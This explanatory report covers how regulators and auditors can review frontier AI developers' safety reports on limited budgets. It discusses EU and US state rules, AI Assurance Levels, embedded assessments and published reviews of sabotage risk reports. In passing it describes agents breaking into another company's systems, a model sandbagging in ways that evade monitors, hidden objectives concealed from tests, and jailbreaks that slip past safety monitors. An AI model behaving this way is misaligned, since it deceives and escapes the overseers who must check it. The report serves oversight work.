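# How deeply to review AI developers' safety reports when audit budgets are limited

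## What developers submit, who reviews it and with what resources

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write documents that describe the dangerous things their models could do and what the companies have done about them. They did this voluntarily for some years, but the European Union, California and New York now have laws that require such documents. Several governments have also set up offices that test models or receive what developers send. These offices are small, the documents are long, and most of the evidence behind the documents is stored on the developers' own computers. An office therefore has to decide how many hours to spend checking whether a document is true, and which other documents to leave unread.

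A safety report is any document in which a developer describes a system's risks and safeguards. The best-known kind is the system card (some developers call it a "model card"), which a developer publishes when it releases a model. It usually describes the model, its safeguards, and the tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, along with their results. Customers, journalists and outside researchers read system cards, but none of them has a duty to check them, and few have the access they would need to do so.

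A risk report has a wider scope. It covers the developer's models and internal practices as of a given date, weighs the threats against the safeguards, and assesses how much risk remains. Its readers are the company's management, any outside reviewers the company invites, and the public, who may get a redacted version.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. It might support this with two further claims, that the model refuses such requests and that users cannot remove the refusals, and support each of those with a set of test results. A safety case is meant for decision-makers, such as executives or regulators. Because the author has to lay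 out the steps, these readers can look for the claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models underneath chatbots, agents and other products. Providers of the most advanced ones must also address "systemic" risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Many large developers have chosen to demonstrate compliance through the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced its safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter,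 and Meta did not sign. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Signatories to the Code write two documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, describes how the company manages systemic risk in general: its risk tiers, its criteria for acceptable risk, the mitigations for each tier, and who is responsible. The company must give the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

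The second document, the Model Report, is closer to a safety case than anything California or New York requires. It contains a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable and the conditions that would invalidate that justification. It also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the developer ran and scored them, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first submits an interim report. Signatories also send updates on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

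For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which let reviewers look beyond the developer's summary. The developer draws these samples itself, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss harmful outputs. If one output in twenty were harmful, five random samples would include at least one harmful output only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

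The Code binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not oblige officials to read what those companies submit. Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office first asks for documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if the answers are insufficient, can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

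It used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not joined informal compliance talks. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A missing document prompted one of these inquiries and incidents prompted another, but it's less clear what would prompt a close review of a Model Report that arrived on time, looked complete and preceded no accident.

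### What California and New York require

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) announced the first of the two American state laws on 29 September 2025. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

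A large developer must publish a framework on its website, much as in Europe. With each new model, it publishes a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the same information. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

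Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" these incident reports, which developers write after something has gone wrong. The law does not require official review of the framework, the transparency report or the quarterly summary.

New York's law follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical, though the wording differs slightly. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one "in detail" of how the developer "handles"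 it. New York's wording might give an official more to work with when a framework is vague. New York also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must review those reports, but again the duty to review covers nothing else. The office can make further rules, however, and the statute says it may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

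| Document | Where it goes | Must an official review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office, unredacted apart from national-security exceptions for the Model Report | No duty in the Code; the AI Office may ask for more or test the model |
| Framework and transparency report (California, New York) | The developer's website, with redactions allowed | No |
| Summary of risk from internal use (California, New York) | A state office, in confidence | No |
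| Critical safety incident report (California, New York) | A state office | Yes |

Both states let developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they keep the full text for five years. A California official who starts from the published framework may therefore find gaps that an EU official reading the same company's filing would not. Both states also impose civil penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban has little effect until someone discovers that a statement is false.

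### The reviewers' staff and money

In the United States, the federal body with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Developers can choose whether to submit models to it for testing before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), an advocacy memo from the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that Congress should give it at least $100 million a year. The $15 million comes from a May 2026 article by IFP, another think tank, so the figure deserves less trust than one from a government budget.

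Sexton also describes what can happen without systematic review. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 through an export control directive. According to Sexton, the order followed a tip from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, and did not rest on any finding that Fable 5 was riskier than its rivals. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Relying only on tips is a poor way to choose what to review, although a tip is a good reason to look at a particular case.

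The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and there are channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel members are advisers, so their number doesn't show how many officials have time to go through a Model Report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works by agreement with developers. A fair comparison of the AI Office, the UK institute and CAISI would need dated counts of the people in each who examine models and reports, and their funding. CAISI's reported total does not separate out that work.

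New York's law, as published by the State Senate, requires large developers to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering it, so the office's budget need not compete with other public services. The law does not specify how large the office should be.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at nine existing audit regimes, most of them American, to estimate how many staff a public body would need to audit AI. They took the number of public staff who work on audits in an industry and scaled it to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States at the time. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 full-time staff, from aviation 600 to 900, and from cybersecurity at nuclear plants 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US may need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks stay high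 and the market stays concentrated.

That is a twentyfold spread, and Stein and colleagues call the numbers a first, simplistic estimate. They also concede that an industry's revenue may not reflect its need for audits. Their second estimate, which adds up individual tasks, is more useful for thinking about depth. Judging the evidence in a governance audit, which is largely an examination of documents, takes less than one full-time person for one to two weeks. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend a long time trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Within one to three years, this would take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks are high. Using special tooling to draw out the model's hidden capabilities and tendencies would take about as much labour again. All these figures are for one model or one significant update. Testing the model as well as examining documents can therefore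 take at least twenty times the labour.

A budget like CAISI's, at $15 million, would pay for 60people if each cost $250,000 a year with overheads and computing, a round number chosen for illustration. They would provide 720 person-months of work a year. At 20 to 200 person-months per model for the two kinds of testing together, the whole staff could test roughly 4 to 36 models a year, with nobody left to read developers' reports.

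Soares names seven companies that signed the safety chapter. If each had one leading model under the Code, the AI Office would have about fourteen Model Reports to read each year from six-monthly updates, not counting reports on new releases.

### Depth, coverage and two kinds of bad report

Review depth is how far a reviewer looks beyond the text of a report. The simplest measure is hours spent, but depth also depends on the reviewer's access and on how much primary evidence they check directly. Primary evidence is the logs, transcripts, models and records from which the developer wrote the report. Two reviewers can each spend forty hours on the same Model Report and reach quite different depths if only one of them can open the test logs.

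Coverage is the share of reports, or of claims within a report, that a reviewer selects for review. An office can raise it by hiring, by reading faster, or by narrowing the set of reports it considers itself responsible for. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has pressed the Commission to use its new powers, favoured the last approach, telling Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

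Detection probability is the chance that a review finds a false statement when the report contains one. It depends on the depth of the review and heavily on how the report came to be misleading.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with nerve agents. The figure is true for requests in English, but the report omits the testers' results in two other languages, where refusals fell to 70%. This is incomplete documentation, meaning that the report omits, blurs or selects facts but contains no invented evidence. An attentive reader could notice that the report never mentions languages and ask which ones were tested.

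Now suppose that the developer never tested the other languages. Its report still includes a table showing refusal rates of 97% or more on 400 requests in each of three languages, and an employee has written transcripts to match. This is fabricated documentation, which contains evidence that someone invented or altered to mislead. An attentive reader who wonders about other languages will find a false answer in the table, so ten hours of careful reading might well expose the first report but not this one.

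An office with a fixed budget has to trade depth of review against coverage. If it has H review hours for N reports, picks reports at random, and spends h hours on each one it picks, then each report has a chance a = H/(Nh) of being reviewed. Doubling the depth therefore halves the coverage. If D(h) is the chance that the office exposes a false report by reviewing it for h hours, the expected number of false reports it exposes is the number that exist, times a, times D(h).

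With 1,000 hours and 20 reports, 4 of them false, the office could spend 50 hours on each report. If a 50-hour review exposes a false report one time in five, the office can expect to expose 0.8 false reports (4 × 1 × 0.2). It could instead spend 200 hours on each of five reports. If a 200-hour review exposes a false report three times in five, the expected number is 0.6 (4 × 0.25 × 0.6), so the shallow review of all twenty does better. But if the false reports are better made, so that a 50-hour review exposes only one in ten while a 200-hour review still exposes three in five, the expected number drops to 0.4 for the shallow review and stays at 0.6 for the deep one. Reviewing a quarter of the reports for four times as long exposes more false reports on average only if the longer review is more than four times as likely to detect one.

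## Levels of review and what each can find

Extra review hours help only if reviewers use them to examine more of the evidence behind the report. A fifth reading of a system card adds little to the fourth, but an afternoon with the test logs could answer a question the card leaves open. Review therefore deepens in steps, each of which gives reviewers something new to compare with the report.

### From reading the report to watching the developer

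Reviewers who only read a developer's report need a few days and no special access. They can check whether the figures agree with one another and whether the conclusion follows from them, but they have to take every number on trust. The developer that reported a 98% refusal rate for requests about nerve agents left out its worse results in two other languages. Reviewers who only read that report might notice that the languages were missing, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had left out bad results.

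Questioning the report's authors takes a few meetings or a written questionnaire. Reviewers can ask which languages the team tested and what happened to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a detailed questionnaire about internal practices to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the answers contained information not in public documents. An answer is still a company representation, a statement that reviewers accept without checking against other evidence. A dishonest developer can lie, although a specific lie is harder to explain away later than a vague report.

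Reviewers who can read unredacted documents depend less on asking the right question. They might see the full safety case, the test plan, incident reports and internal risk assessments, many of which staff wrote for colleagues rather than the public. If the test plan lists tests in three languages and the report gives results for only one, reviewers can find the omission without asking about it. The developer still decides which documents to hand over, and reviewers have to trust that the documents describe what people did.

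Re-running a sample of the developer's tests takes specialists, computing time and access to the right version of the model, but it can expose invented results. Suppose the developer reported a 97% refusal rate for a language it never tested. If reviewers send the model 400 requests in that language and it refuses 70% of them, they have found a serious problem, because two samples of that size from a model that truly refuses 97% of the time would rarely differ by more than three percentage points. Reviewers still have to trust that the results they did not re-run are accurate and that the model they tested is the one customers use.

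A re-run also can't show whether the developer ran a test ten times and reported the best result. Reviewers can check this in the logs, which record when each test ran, on which version of the model, and which runs the developer discarded. Interviews with the people who ran the tests can show where they departed from the written procedure. Staff often know things that nobody has written down, as Charnock and colleagues point out, though they may censor themselves in front of an outsider.

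This work can take months, and it is expensive even when software does most of the reading. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Their AI-assisted analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. Reviewers who read logs are therefore trusting that the logs are complete, when they can have gaps that nobody intended.

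The levels of review described so far cover the developer during the review period. Under continuous monitoring, reviewers keep watching its systems through automated alerts, evaluators based in its offices, or both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this by keeping at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Continuous monitoring can reveal that a developer loosened a filter a week after an audit, or never made a repair that it promised. It takes up staff time on both sides, and evaluators who stay for years may lose some of their independence. Charnock et al. suggest that off-site colleagues periodically review the evaluators' findings. Even then, everyone has to trust that the monitoring works and covers all the systems that matter.

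### The four AI Assurance Levels

A regulator who hears that an independent audit found no problems can't tell how many of these steps the auditors took. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. An AAL indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

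| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an external interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews about governance | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Achievable already |
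| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; safety cases; staff in several departments | Re-running a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
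| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
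| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; inspections of buildings at short notice | Verification of hardware; several independent audit teams; bounties for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely novel evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered directly, so they could say that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. But they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

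Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deliberate deception, so a clean AAL-2 audit is much better evidence against carelessness than against fraud. Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes are very high, even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors. AAL-4 is for those cases, such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. It depends partly on cryptographic records that the company can't secretly alter.

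The authors give cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. If the US testing body CAISI spent all of its reported $15 million on audits, it could buy 25 to 50 at AAL-1 or at most about 15 at AAL-2. The AAL-2 estimate may be too low when there are many logs to read. METR and Redwood's bill for AI-assisted analysis of a single incident was about as large as the estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

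Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced companies reach AAL-2 soon. They don't otherwise settle which level suits which developer.

### Abstraction errors

Higher levels of review give an auditor, among other things, a broader view of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

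Suppose auditors spend three weeks on a developer's public chatbot and correctly find that it can't reliably help with a serious cyberattack. Meanwhile, the developer is testing a more capable, unreleased model with its safety filters off, on machines that can reach the internet. Although the audit is accurate, a regulator who concludes from it that the developer poses little cyber risk has made an abstraction error by treating a finding about one product as a finding about the whole company.

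The auditors needed to know what else the developer was running, which they could not have learned from more hours with the chatbot. At AAL-1, they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them about this. At higher levels, records of computing use can help, because an undisclosed model still has to run on chips somewhere.

Similarly, a safeguard can cover nearly all traffic and still miss most of the danger. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

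### Whether the readiness dates have held

AAL-1 was already achievable, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. AAL-2 was meant to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods.

The nearest attempt by mid-2026 was much smaller. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic on what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access much like an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in July and August took six days on site.

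Developers agreed to longer engagements in the autumn. By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to give a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI commentator thezvi. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will see selected models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), as well as training data and monitoring systems.

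That is roughly the duration and access that AAL-2 calls for, but the terms leave some doubt about how much of the evidence will become public. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

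The conditions attached to the forecast are only partly in place. There has been progress on secure access: MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Methods and terms are less settled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there are no agreed standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

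AAL-2 seems to be running at least six months late, and no audit published by late November 2026 appears to be labeled AAL-2. An AAL-3 audit by early 2027 looks unlikely. It would need a multiyear engagement, authority to examine anything in the company, and payment from someone other than the company. But Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly.

### What documents add to an embedded assessment

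Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can test live systems and talk to staff also review documents, because documents let evaluators examine how the developer reached its own conclusions.

Anthropic, for example, has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of the harmful behaviour in its tests. The underlying assessment could show whether the testers used weak attacks or skipped part of the monitoring system, either of which would inflate the figure. Evaluators can use incident reports and agent logs to see how safeguards performed against real misbehaviour, and to decide which systems to attack and whom to interview. They still need to carry out the attacks, however. At Anthropic, METR found that basic jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) reliably evaded the monitors.

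Sharing documents also creates legal risk. Once a developer has given outsiders its board minutes or incident reports, a court may be able to order their disclosure. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Lawyers and other staff also have to find the relevant documents and remove personal data and out-of-scope material, which can slow the assessment. The legal risk and extra work make developers reluctant to share their most candid records.

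An embedded team also has access to more material than it can check, so it has to choose what to read, just as a regulator does. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their capacity just keeping up.

### Objections to deep access

Developers' most obvious worry is trade secrets. An evaluator on site may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of the assessment, and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks, nuclear regulators and defence facilities already manage this problem. Developers can supply the laptops, escort visitors, screen what leaves the building and require a waiting period before an evaluator works for a rival. They add that evaluators under strong restrictions might in some respects pose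 less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. That seems fair when comparing one evaluator with one employee, but evaluators come in addition to employees, so the total risk still rises somewhat.

Protecting secrets can also make an assessment less useful to everyone outside the company. In November 2026 METR published a study of how quickly AI development was accelerating at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as writing that the redactions covered some of the findings that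 most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR where they would otherwise have trusted Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would at least let an official check whether the redacted parts support the conclusion.

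The security objection to deep access is that each additional person who has it gives attackers another way in. Someone who stole an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls. Charnock and colleagues see this as a reason to bring evaluators on site, where the developer controls the devices and nobody has to send credentials over the internet. Brundage and colleagues also point to sealed computing environments that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not used in production. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of an embedded assessment that examined the controls that contain a developer's own AI agents. These safeguards are therefore less well tested for some of the systems that matter most.

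Deep reviews can also delay other work. Staff have to explain systems to outsiders, and live tests may set off false alarms. Developers can avoid some of this delay by letting evaluators test checkpoints while training continues, so that testing doesn't hold up a release. Charnock and colleagues note that incidents also cause delays, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development. But this supports only reviews that would have prevented an incident, and nobody knows how many would.

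Deep review is a greater burden on evaluators than on developers. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may take staff away from testing models before release. Apollo's team of six will provide 24 person-months of work over four months, and plans to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. If the four months cover all four claims, each will get six person-months. An office with 60 staff could run 30 assessments the size of Apollo's each year if it did nothing else. Standard contracts and experience should reduce the burden, but reviewing a few claims deeply will still take time that could have gone to many shallow reviews.

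Developers might also fear what a deep review will find. Charnock and colleagues largely accept this as a risk developers must bear, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be worth little. They do worry that a voluntary system exposes only the developers that cooperate. One possible remedy they mention is a clause letting a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This could get more companies to take part, but it would be bad for readers, who could no longer tell how many unfavourable assessments had gone unpublished.

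### Claims that behavioural tests cannot settle

In a behavioural test, evaluators give a model a task or question and judge what it does. With better access, they can run more tests or harder ones. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even these will never be enough to verify certain claims.

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one demonstration is enough. They can also bound how much bias or error a model shows under specified conditions. It is harder to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues while appearing to follow its instructions. A model that hides its objective whenever evaluators are watching produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

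How much behavioural testing can prove about hidden objectives depends on how consistently a model can conceal them. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one test out of a hundred, 300 clean tests lower the chance to about 0.5%. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly, the chance stays at 10% after any number of clean tests.

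Nobody has shown that today's models can conceal an objective perfectly, but there are signs that they sometimes could. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when prompted, can deliberately underperform on tests in ways that evade monitors built to catch this. They also describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". The company's automated evaluations missed its severe misalignment, but it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Because the simulation was itself a behavioural test, this case is better evidence against those evaluations than against behavioural testing in general.

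Even an honest model may behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. More varied tests can reduce that problem, but they would not help against a model that recognised them all as tests.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside the model. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators could also disable particular components to see whether the model stops refusing dangerous requests, and compare the model before and after its safety training. They would require all three kinds of evidence for a claim, because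 any one of them could be misleading on its own.

This proposal also calls for caution, because a probe can give repeatable results without measuring what matters for safety, and a developer could train a model to score well on a known probe. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their method is that it would merely replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They also say that secure environments can currently support some of this work on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models. If trials fail, Seth and Sankarapu would prefer that governments ask developers to support narrower claims rather than accept weaker evidence.

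Their reading of the law is less convincing than their argument about tests. They list California's SB 53 among the instruments that assume access to evidence independent verifiers can't currently obtain. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. An official enforcing it can check whether a developer described its tests truthfully without determining whether the model has such an objective.

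A developer can also claim that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model had a hidden objective. Evaluators can test this by instructing a capable model to escape from its restricted environment, or by trying to get harmful actions past the monitors. Seth and Sankarapu think such safeguards complement evidence about the model itself, since the two address different questions. But reviewers with limited hours do better to start with the claim about safeguards, because a few weeks of attempts can prove it false.

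## What reviews of AI safety reports have found

Outsiders have rarely examined a developer's safety report in depth and published what they found. METR has done so for three Anthropic documents. It first published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and a second review under the same title covered Anthropic's revised version. METR then published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Another team, working from public documents, reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

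For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR collected evidence from four companies and made its own assessment, rather than reviewing a developer's argument.

These cases are few and all voluntary, since the developers either invited the reviewers or chose to publish the argument. None of the reviews was designed to detect fabrication, although the first included a check for misrepresentation.

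| What the reviewers examined | Reviewer and time | Access | Checked directly | Accepted on trust | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR, 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted text, draft internal review, samples of test data, written answers, calls with staff | Redactions, data samples, one employee's account | Most answers about training; an estimate of growth in computing | Corrected passages about training; revised its threat models |
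| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | METR, 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted text, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions; the model's behaviour in METR's own tests | Answers about training and internal scans | Revised the report, which settled two significant and six minor issues |
| Automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 report | METR, 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some internal monitoring results | Survey wording; the model's abilities in METR's own tests | Survey answers; summaries of follow-up conversations | METR expected corrections to the account of the survey |
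| DeepMind's safety case | Barrett and colleagues, three months | Public documents, brief contact with DeepMind | Logic, definitions, cited literature | Reported test scores | Nothing during the review, which was a single response |
| Four companies' internal use of AI agents | METR, for the period 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal models with their full written reasoning; non-public information | Models' abilities and behaviour | Companies' accounts of how they use and monitor AI | No developer's report to revise |

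METR gives dates for its reviews but not hours, so only the DeepMind review has a labour figure. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. An office with 60 staff could do 180 reviews of that size a year if it did nothing else.

### A question that corrected the pilot report

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own and against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might plant flaws in code or secretly undermine safety research.

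Part of the argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Such models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read it. But if a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up. The argument therefore depended on how Anthropic had trained the model, which outsiders couldn't see.

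METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. It first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

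This is the clearest example in these reviews of outsiders getting a developer to correct a fact that its argument depended on. They only had to ask a specific question and follow up. But Anthropic found the error in its own records, and a developer that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated its first answer.

METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had done one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The design is good because an employee who doesn't know the official answer can't easily match it, but one interview is very little evidence.

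Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over earlier models. Anthropic supported this claim with an estimate of "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms. METR received the estimate and some of the method but could not directly verify the figures. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided against it because the collection didn't closely match what the monitors were designed to detect.

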